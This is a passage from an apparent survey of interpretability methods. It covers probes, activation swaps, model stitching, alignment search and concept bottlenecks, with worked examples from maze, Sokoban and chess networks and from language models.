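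The reply is right that the stripping test can't be decisive if it rejects a correct direction, but the underlying problem remains. A researcher who wants to know how the network normally works would be wrong to name the first two units, whatever we call the mistake. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper, which kept the word "illusion" in its title.

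In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also criticize this, pointing out that many directions could pass such a test because the hypothesis amounts to "return the other answer". They add that a search with trained parameters needs many training examples and separate test examples.

### Activations outside their normal range

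In the toy network, no input can produce the hidden unit values (3, 2, 1). Emneby and colleagues tried to limit the risk of creating such impossible combinations by copying only values that the first person's run had produced. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The toy example also copies a real value, which is normal along its own direction but abnormal in combination with the rest. However, Emneby and colleagues were working in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider dormant pathways less likely.

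Setting activations to zero carries a similar risk. If a coordinate normally lies between 5 and 9, the reader never received a zero there in training, and its errors may have nothing to do with the missing information. This could inflate the double-dissociation scores for subspaces in recurrent networks, which were measured by zeroing a block of coordinates at every time step. The unfamiliar zeros can't easily explain why each block mattered mainly for its own task, but replacing the coordinates with values from other inputs would be a better test.

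Tiwari and colleagues ran checks that other studies could reasonably adopt. They confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and that removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length on average. The model's next-token predictions also changed little overall, by 0.11 nats.

Interventions can also produce false negatives. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that components which normally do nothing can take over when a researcher disables another component, so an intervention may have no effect even though the network was using the information.

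### Checks for a probe at an interface

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort and use the maze program as the example. The hypothesis is that the first of the program's two numbers encodes whether the path goes left or right, and that the chooser uses this information.

1. Decode the direction of the path from the interface, using mazes that the probe hasn't seen and in which wall colour varies independently of the path. Compare the result with a control task built around the likeliest shortcut, with the same probe on an untrained copy of the program, and with a probe on the raw picture. If the probe has a penalty, try several values and carry all the resulting directions forward to the next check.

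2. Copy the value along the probe's direction from one maze into another, and count how often the mouse makes the predicted move. Use separate pairs of mazes for choosing the penalty and for the final count. Run the same swap with random directions of similar variance, and with the whole interface. If the single direction works but the whole interface doesn't, suspect a dormant pathway. Also check whether the altered activations resemble any that occur naturally.

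3. Check that the swap is selective, which means that it changes what it should and nothing else. Copying the left-right value shouldn't affect moves up and down. If the program also draws a map from the same two numbers, see whether the map changes. A swap that alters everything may have hit a direction that many parts of the network share, like the two directions in GPT-2 that copying and much else depend on.

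4. Search for routes around the interface. Copy both numbers from maze A into a run on maze B. If the chooser has no other source of information, its move must now match the one for maze A every time, and any remaining influence of maze B has come by another route. To locate that route, train a new probe inside the chooser while both numbers stay fixed at A's values, and see where it can still decode B's path.

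In a transformer, the residual stream makes the fourth check the hardest to pass. That check also affects how to interpret the second. If swapping a number doesn't change what the mouse does, the chooser may not use that information, or it may be getting it from somewhere else.

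## Probing for goals and plans in game-playing networks

Game-playing networks are good for testing whether researchers can find the part of a network that chooses actions and read the information that reaches it. These networks have to choose moves, and researchers can see all their input and rearrange the board as they like. The networks in this section were trained with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to reward.

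### Subtracting an objective from the weights

In an early attempt to find a network's objective in its weights rather than its activations, an alignment researcher trained a small network on a reward A until it had learned its environment well, then trained it further on an unrelated reward B. Since the network had little left to learn about the environment, the second round should mostly have changed whatever stored its objective. The researcher then subtracted this change in weights from the network trained on A, which should have produced a network that avoided B. The subtraction damaged the network's general performance, and after a little retraining on A to repair it, the network showed no sign of avoiding B.

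The method depended on the network computing its actions from its knowledge and its objective, so that training on a new reward would need to change only the objective. But training can also change the habits that turn observations directly into actions, and the difference in weights mixes these changes. The method also required that reversing a weight change reverse its effect on behaviour, which isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network. The researcher suggested averaging the changes over many different rewards, so that the irrelevant ones might cancel. Averaging can't help if the network has no separate objective, only a collection of habits that different situations trigger.

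### Reading the position of the cheese

The same researcher and a colleague next tried probes. They first defined an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selecting mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to its target outcome. A thermostat's criterion is the stored room temperature. For a program that looks for cheese in a maze, the criterion has to include the cheese's current location, so some activations should track that location and feed into the mechanism that selects actions.

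The experiments used maze-solving networks that other researchers had trained to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a network competently pursues a goal that its training was not meant to instil. Each network receives a picture of the maze and processes it in a series of convolutional layers. Each layer consists of channels, which are grids of activations that roughly match the layout of the picture. One network went to the cheese, another to the top right corner, and a third had random weights.

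The two researchers used two kinds of linear probe. A full-image probe takes every activation in the chosen channels and predicts a coordinate, such as the horizontal position of the cheese. A convolutional probe takes the activations at a single grid position and predicts whether the cheese is there, using the same weights at every position. The convolutional probe has far fewer weights than the full-image probe, and each maze provides one training example per grid position.

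In the middle and later layers, the position of the cheese was easier to decode in the cheese-seeker than in the other two networks. The researchers then added to the mazes a red gem that was irrelevant to the cheese-seeker's task. The cheese and the mouse remained easy to decode in the later layers, but the gem was only about as easy to decode as in the untrained network. The gem was also harder to find in the input picture, but that may not explain its low score, because the mouse was even harder to find there and was still easy to decode in the later layers.

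These results suggest that the network retains the information it uses and gradually loses the rest, but they are weak evidence about its goal. The researchers had no way to locate the part that selects actions, so they probed most of the layers and assumed that selection happens late. A high probe score for cheese is equally compatible with seeking cheese and avoiding it. The method also failed on the corner-seeker, because all the networks encoded the position of the top right corner. The researchers originally described probe scores as a proxy for mutual information, but withdrew that claim after a commenter pointed out that probes measure only usable information.

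*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a network has learned a model of the world only if a probe of the same simple kind can't read that model directly from the input. The position of the cheese probably fails this test, since a patch of distinctive colour in the input reveals it.

### Editing the cheese channels

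In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) went on to intervene. Their main network came from the same family and was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In mazes where the two routes diverged, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter because the mouse has to walk around walls.

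Mini and colleagues looked at the 128 channels about halfway through the network and picked out by eye 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry more than the position of the cheese, and the extra information is leakage if we label them "cheese position".

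The result is less clear when averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes. Swapping the cheese channels with those from a random maze changed the move probabilities by 1.26%, while a swap that kept the cheese in place changed them by 0.88%, about 70% as much. Swapping 11 random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location was not kept, but most of their effect did not depend on its location.

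Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value, which often sent it towards the corresponding part of the maze. They scored control by the geometric mean probability of a correct move on the way to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. On a path of ten steps, these scores correspond to 1.3% and 2.6% chances of walking straight there. Control was weakest for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the information must also reach the later layers by routes that Mini and colleagues had not found.

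In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, and in most mazes the mouse then behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. A vector that drew the mouse towards the corner when added did not repel it when subtracted. As with the weights, a change and its reverse did not have opposite effects. The edits seem to alter the part of the network that registers cheese, not the part that settles the trade-off between cheese and corner.

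The label is roughly right by comparison with the maze program in the opening section, but the link is only one of several, and nobody has found a separate part that makes the choice.

### Redirecting a search

Some alignment researchers hope to change a network's goal by editing the target of an internal search. The forum post *the pointer resolution problem* lists the steps: find the network's concept of what people want it to pursue, find the process that searches for ways to reach a target, and set that process's input to the concept. This would be the most valuable use of a narrow interface, because a single edit there could replace the goal and leave the network's abilities intact.

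According to the post, the concepts people care about may be fuzzy inside the network. A more basic objection is that the network may not contain a search process whose target can be swapped. Partial success is also of little use with this method, because an overseer can't redirect a search without finding both the search and its target. A partial reading of a network's activations can still serve as a warning sign.

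The maze network gives no clear sign of such a search. Networks that play Sokoban do.

### Plans on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a recurrent network called DRC that plays this game. DRC is "model-free" because nothing in its design simulates the consequences of a move. It has three layers, each with 32 channels laid out like the board, and runs through all three layers three times before every move.

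Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, yet it did far better than the same kind of probe on the raw board. By Li and colleagues' standard, the network has learned something that isn't plainly visible in its input. Including activations from neighbouring squares improved the predictions little, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square concerned.

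Together, the predictions for all the squares form a picture of the plan, usually a set of connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan became more accurate as the network kept computing.

They then tested whether the network acts on these plans, using levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to the start of the long route. The table shows how often the player then solved the level by the long route.

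| Layer edited | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the activations along the probes' directions thus usually changes the behaviour as the plan implies. The results for random directions are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, and the 200 levels of each kind are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, the edits to the player's route worked almost every time.

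Bush and colleagues could decode the plan about equally well from all three layers, which suggests that every layer revises the same plan. They did not find a planner that passes a finished plan to the rest of the network. Moving a probe from one layer to the next therefore does not cross a boundary between modules.

### From a plan to a move

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another DRC network in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", most of which are active on squares where the player or a box will later move in a particular direction. Some represent moves up to about ten steps ahead and others represent later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

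To test this division, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a set of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 random path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference. But the test involved only one ability, so it can't show a double dissociation.

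The weights between these channels explain how the plan forms:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. At each pass, the weights extend these marks by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet.
3. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so that another path can grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

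Bush and colleagues had already suspected, from how the decoded plans grew, that the network searches from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues tested step 3 by making the negative values positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. Their account also led to a fix for the network's failure on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, where the marks faded before the ends met. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25.

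The network has a narrow link, but it comes after the planning. Four channels, one for each direction, pick out the planned move at the player's current square. Four more spread that move across the board, and the final part of the network reads it from there. Taufeeque and colleagues edited each group of channels so that the player would make a different move, and compared the results with those of edits along the directions of earlier probes.

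| What was edited | Edits that produced the intended move |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for player moves | 20.7% |

On a 10 × 10 board, the path channels have 5,900 activations, which the link reduces to a choice among four moves, or 2 bits. This is close to the two numbers in the maze program. But a probe at the link can recover only the next move, which anyone can learn by watching the player for one more step. The targets, the rest of the plan and the rejected alternatives remain in the path channels.

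Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that these eight channels are completely responsible for the next move. Their edits show that these channels can determine the move, but other channels may also influence it, because the final part of the network receives all 32 channels of the last layer.

The table also shows that the probes scored lower, which Taufeeque and colleagues attribute to the weight the probes gave to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the player, even though the player's path channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

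The objective in this network is harder to find than the plan. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so it favours short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no variable that stores a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner. When they started the network with a 13-step and a 7-step route, each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. The preference for short routes is a side effect of how fast plans grow, so no probe could find it as a message on a link.

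The network does run this search, but it doesn't hold the search's target in a single place. The targets have their own channels, and the network also feeds the picture into every layer at every pass. Redirecting the search would mean changing where it starts, and editing only the target channels would leave the picture's signal in place.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and weights in four more networks with the same design. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the main network, and they don't know what determines when it switches from one box to another. The neat correspondence between channels and squares may also depend heavily on the convolutional design, which a language model lacks.

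The plan is easy enough for AI systems to find. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, asked a group of six AI agents whether a trained Sokoban network formed plans. The agents had no web access and were not given Bush and colleagues' results. On average they recovered 8.3 of 11 findings. They did best at probing and worse at interventions, and they did not find that the network searches from both ends. The underlying models may have seen the original paper in training, but memory probably explains little of the result, because the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings when used in other research set-ups.

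### A chess network that finds a move and plays another

Leela Chess Zero is a much stronger player, and its network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues showed that the network represents moves it would make later in a line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead and process several lines, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

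Jenner and colleagues identified an attention head that contributes part of this look-ahead by carrying information from the third move's destination square to the first move's destination square. On a given board, this connection is a single entry in a 64 × 64 table of attention weights, and deleting it often makes the correct first move much less likely.

Reading the solution at such a link doesn't reveal what the network will play. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off the later layers and let the network's output stage choose a move from the earlier layers' output. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer chose the winning move but the full network chose another. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved,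 and in 61.6% of cases, deleting the single attention entry had a larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 entries.

In 63.4% of these puzzles, the winning move ranked first until the last MLP. The network usually switched from a sacrifice or another forcing move to a quiet one. In 97.0% of cases, its separate output for judging positions rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the move it chose. The last layer still helps overall, since removing it lowered the network's playing strength from 2,268 to 1,670 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

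Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change of move to a learned preference for safe play. When they shifted activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. With the same shift, it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general collection that had not been solved at any layer, so the shift does more than uncover a suppressed answer. They have not traced how the network implements the preference. In terms of the maze program, the parts that look ahead send a readable message to the chooser over a narrow link, but in these positions another input to the chooser decides the move.

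## When the two sides encode information differently

Two modules can encode the same information differently. The early part of the maze program might represent the path to the cheese as an angle, while the chooser works with four scores, one for each move. Some step between them then has to convert the angle into scores. A researcher's probe on the link between them has its own limits, so it may miss information that the chooser can extract, or extract information that the chooser can't.

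### What a linear reader requires

Several parts of a transformer read the residual stream linearly. An attention head's value route multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, and so does the output layer, which scores every possible next token. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) uses this to explain why simple probes succeed so often.

Their theorem concerns a property, such as "this text is about France", that occurs in many contexts and that a linear reader can recover. According to the theorem, whatever the reader learns about this property reaches it through one fixed subspace, regardless of the context. The proof takes three steps:

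1. The reader multiplies the activations h by a matrix, and some weighted sum of the results depends only on the property. The matrix and the weights combine into a single direction w, so the reading is w·h.
2. Two contexts with the same value of the property must give the same reading, so w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0. Their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.
3. Split each activation into a part along w and a perpendicular remainder. The remainder adds nothing to the reading, so everything the reader learns about the property comes from the part along w, and w is the same in every context.

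Most of this conclusion is already in the premise, because the theorem covers only properties that a linear reader can recover. It therefore doesn't show which properties a network encodes linearly, and it would also hold for an accidental readout from an untrained network. It also describes only what one reader receives. The activations may contain more about France in directions perpendicular to w, where other components can read it. The writer may also use a direction other than w, since a signal at 60 degrees to w still reaches the reader at half strength.

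Saurez and colleagues also predict that the word "France" produces an activation that points along the France direction. This also assumes that the word expresses little else. They tested the prediction in Llama 3-8B by comparing the name of a class with descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, the name was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. With only the names as directions, the best head sorted animals into six groups with 84% accuracy. In GPT-2 small, which has the same kinds of linear readers, the best head reached 25%, compared with 17% for guessing. GPT-2 small may have learned less about animals, but researchers still have to check the prediction in each model.

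### When the reader is nonlinear

Each neuron in an MLP reads a single direction, but together the neurons can recover properties that no single direction carries. Suppose the maze program's two numbers, a and b, are each −1 or 1, and the mouse should go left when they are equal and right when they differ. A linear classifier gets at most three of the four combinations right. Two ReLU neurons are enough to get all four, because

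ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b)

is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they differ.

Saurez and colleagues showed that a trained network can learn such a code. They trained a two-layer transformer on division in a number system that wraps around at 97, where 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They replaced the usual linear output layer with an MLP, and trained a linear probe on the same activations without letting it influence the network. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, and the linear probe about 20%. In some runs, the network instead arranged its representations of the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded too.

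This gap could not have appeared with a linear output layer, because that layer would itself have been a linear probe with the network's full accuracy. Guessing gives about 1% accuracy, so the probe recovered some of the information, but it missed most of what the MLP could decode. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that information is absent when the module that reads it is nonlinear.

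A probe can also fail because the researcher's label and the network's code differ by one nonlinear step. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes could tell black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the probes instead classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer. The colour of a disc depends on whose disc it is and which colour is to move, in the same way that left and right depend on a and b above.

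The survey also notes that two prominent theoretical arguments for linear encoding apply only to the last layer, just before a linear output. Researchers have found other encodings elsewhere, such as days of the week arranged on a circle and, in a small recurrent network, a symbol's position stored in the length of a vector instead of its direction. It is less clear how much such encodings matter for large models. A circle still lies in a plane that linear methods can find, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model that computes with a variable encoded in a truly nonlinear way.

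### Probes in the shape of the reader

A linear probe can be too weak, and a powerful one can compute the answer itself. As a compromise, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving the probe the same architecture as the component that reads the activations. The probe would then be linear if a linear output layer reads them, and an MLP if an MLP does.

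They applied this to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that receive several words at once. Their probe was a new attention head, and they trained its query and key matrices so that its attention weights predicted which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. They estimated that the structure of an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, an early language model from Google, and up to 25.5 and 27.7 bits from two related models. It did not recover most of the structure from an untrained network. A more restricted probe, which used the same matrix for queries and keys, as some earlier studies had in effect done, extracted at most 23 bits, so some of the information that had seemed to be missing was present in a form that a real attention head could use.

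But the attention weights computed by BERT's own heads did not closely resemble the grammatical structure. The probe's weights are fitted to the label, so it estimates how much a component with that architecture could extract, rather than how much a trained component extracts with its own weights. Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether BERT uses the information, perhaps with each head extracting part of it.

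### Stitching two networks together

A researcher can also let part of a real network do the reading. In model stitching, the front of one trained network supplies the input to the back of another:

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer, keep the front of the first and the back of the second, and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a small trainable map, the stitcher, between the two pieces.
3. Train only the stitcher, so that the combined network does the second network's task as well as possible.
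4. Compare the result with the second network's own performance.

If the combined network works, the back of the second network can use the output of the front of the first, once the stitcher has translated it. Earlier studies usually used the stitched network's accuracy to measure how similarly the two networks work. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues against this measure because accuracy doesn't show which examples a network gets wrong. Two networks that are each right on 90% of images may disagree on as many as 20% of them.

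Networks that rely on different information can also be stitched together. Suppose every 3 in a set of images is red and every 7 is blue. One network learns to recognise the shapes and another the colours. A stitcher can turn the first network's code for "shaped like a 3" into the second network's code for "red", and the combined network will name every digit in the set correctly. The difference between the networks shows up on a blue 3, which the second network would call a 7 and the combined network would call a 3.

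The 2025 paper studies pairs of models that rely on different information, and argues that testing whether the second network can use the first one's representation isn't enough. Adding a test in the backward direction changed its similarity scores considerably and made them more intuitive. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to test both directions. A good stitcher from A to B shows that A contains the information about the task that B contains, but A may contain more. For example, an early layer can often replace a later one, because the later layer is computed from it, but the reverse may fail if the layers in between discard information.

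Two good stitchers would still not reveal that one network recognises shapes and the other colours, because on the original images each network's code can be translated into the other's. To tell the networks apart, a researcher would also need to test them on digits in the wrong colours. The stitcher, like a probe, must be simple, or it could do the task itself.

### The connector between vision and language

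Many models that answer questions about pictures contain a similar map, which they use for every picture they receive. A vision encoder, usually trained separately, turns the picture into vectors. A connector, often just a linear map or a small MLP, then converts these into vectors like those the language model receives for words. Unlike in a stitching experiment, later training often changes the language model too, so it can adapt to the vectors it receives.

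A connector typically learns from the model's answers, and nothing directly rewards it for keeping details that the answers seldom need. The model may therefore do well on common questions even if its connector discards the number on a distant sign. A researcher could check for this by probing for the number on both sides of the connector, or by training a second map from the connector's output back to the encoder's vectors and seeing which parts it can't reconstruct. Even if both methods fail to recover the number from the output, it may still be there in a form that neither can decode.

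A connector can also distort information without losing any. Suppose three pictures have the coordinates (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first picture's nearest neighbour is the second. If the connector multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the second picture moves to (10, 0), and the third becomes the first picture's nearest neighbour. Dividing by 10 would undo the change, so no information is lost, but a language model that responds similarly to nearby vectors may now treat the wrong pictures as alike. Comparing nearest neighbours before and after the connector would reveal this distortion, while an accurate reverse map would show that the original coordinates can still be recovered.

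### Maps that can match anything

A stitcher translates between two networks. Distributed alignment search translates between a network and an algorithm that a researcher has written down, usually by rotating the activations until a few coordinates behave like the algorithm's variables. A rotation will miss a variable in a nonlinear code, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, a match practically always exists. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

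- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task matches any network that solves it, because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself. For example, if every maze produces a different activation vector in a layer, a flexible enough map can identify the maze from its vector, work out the path, and output the path as a coordinate. When a researcher swaps that coordinate for one from another maze, the map only has to return some vector that makes the rest of the network output the right move. The network doesn't need to represent paths, as long as it keeps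 the mazes distinguishable and can produce every move.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using reversible neural networks instead of rotations. In one task, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to report whether the pairs were alike, meaning both matched or neither did. Rotations found the two intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network used them. With flexible maps, this difference between layers disappeared. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible map produced the predicted answer in more than 80% of swaps.

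Other experiments used the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Flexible maps scored perfectly on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In Pythia-410M, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

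Rotations seem more trustworthy because their scores in Pythia-410M rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Allowing only linear maps assumes an answer to how the network encodes its variables, but without that restriction researchers have no principled way to decide how complex the maps can be.

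### Testing the map on new material

One reply is that a map that has only learned the answers should fail on new material. Sutter and colleagues found this when they trained a flexible map on one set of names and it scored low on another.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and base their reply on this point. They argue that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but that most such descriptions explain nothing, because a good explanation predicts what the system will do in untried cases. They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the sense above. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, the same skill should work when arrows replace the faces. A map that fits only the original pictures gives no reason to expect this.

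Researchers can use this to choose between maps after the fact, but not to decide which maps to allow in the first place. Geiger and colleagues expect that decision to depend on the system and the task.

It also may not protect against a problem that affects linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that alignment search can join two unrelated directions into one apparent variable. Suppose a network that adds numbers has a coordinate d, which is 1 if the sum requires a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but which has no effect on the answer. Another coordinate, s, is normally 0, and raising it to 2 adds ten to the answer. A linear map can define new coordinates

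u = d + s and v = d

from which d and s can always be recovered. For a sum without a carry, u and v are both −1. Now copy u = 1 from a sum with a carry and leave v alone. Converting back gives d = −1 and s = 1 − (−1) = 2, so the answer rises by ten, as if the network had used the carry.

The dormant pathways described by Makelov and colleagues are a special case of this. A limit on stretching, like the one Saha and colleagues placed on their linear maps, would have to be very tight to prevent it, because this map stretches one direction only about 2.6 times as much as another. *Parasite Features* proves that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also produce such variables.

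To test this in a real model, the researchers searched Pythia-1B for a rule it should not contain, one that makes a verb singular after "man" and plural after "woman". A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates was enough to let the subject's gender control the verb. This also worked on sentences held out from training, so testing on more sentences of the same kind would not have shown that the rule was spurious. The simplest reason to reject the rule is that the unaltered model doesn't follow it.

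That check does not help when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. One hypothesis, proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that it might compute a carry. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reveal such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map apparently could.

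The researchers then moved the activations to points across the plane that the map had found. In a genuine case, subject-verb number agreement, the unaltered prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own answers. For the carry, the direction that separated the two kinds of sum was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, as with d and s. Removing the whole plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, but most likely the model wasn't using this plane to add. It may still compute a carry in a nonlinear code. If so, rotations are too simple to find that code, and the more flexible map had found only a substitute for it.

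## When human concepts do not fit what the interface carries

A more flexible probe does not help if no human word describes what the two numbers in the maze program carry. Researchers can study this mismatch by building a network in which every number at an interface has a human name from the start, then checking whether each name still describes what its number carries after training.

### Concept bottleneck models

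Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks of this kind. The first part of the network predicts a list of concepts from a picture, such as "has a hooked beak", with one neuron for each. The second part receives only these neurons and predicts the answer, such as the species of bird. The training examples must include the true value of every concept as well as the correct answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

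- Independent: the second part learns from the true concepts, although in use it receives the first part's predictions.
- Sequential: the first part learns the concepts, and the second part then learns from its predictions.
- Joint: both parts learn together, minimising (error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts).

On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 named concepts, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 24.0% for an independently trained one and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The joint model's concept neurons were wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 9% for linear probes for the same concepts on the ordinary network.

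The names also let people correct the model. If the "bone spur" neuron responds to a flaw in an x-ray, a radiologist can set the neuron to zero and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes. This works as intended only if the neuron carries information about bone spurs and nothing else.

### How leakage arises

A concept neuron usually outputs a probability, which can carry information beyond the concept itself, a problem called leakage. Suppose the neuron for "has wings" outputs 0.73 for gulls and 0.71 for terns. Both values count as a correct "yes", but the second part of the network can use the difference to distinguish the species. Joint training encourages this because lowering the probability of a true concept from 0.73 to 0.71 adds only 0.03 nats to the concept error, while distinguishing two equally common species removes up to 0.69 nats from the error on the answer. In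 their bird model, Koh and colleagues also multiplied the concept error by a λ of only 0.01.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed the effect by leaving a single concept in the bottleneck. They trained models to grade arthritis on knee x-rays, using each of ten concepts in turn. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a predictor given the true value of the same concept. If the neuron carried only the concept, the joint models' errors should not be so much lower. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors close to those of the true-concept predictor.

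Sequential training can leak too, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained the first part of a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The second part then had to tell odd digits from even ones using these two probabilities. Neither concept was ever true, so the true labels couldn't help, and guessing would be right half the time, but the model was right 69% of the time. The probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it resembles a 4, which is a clue to which digit it is.

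Mahinpei and colleagues also left out a concept that the task needed. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had neurons for only two of them. When those two have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third. A network given the true values of the two named concepts scored 0.875, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The joint model scored 0.999, so its two neurons must also have carried the third concept. Adding an unnamed neuron for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because that neuron did not reliably take over the concept.

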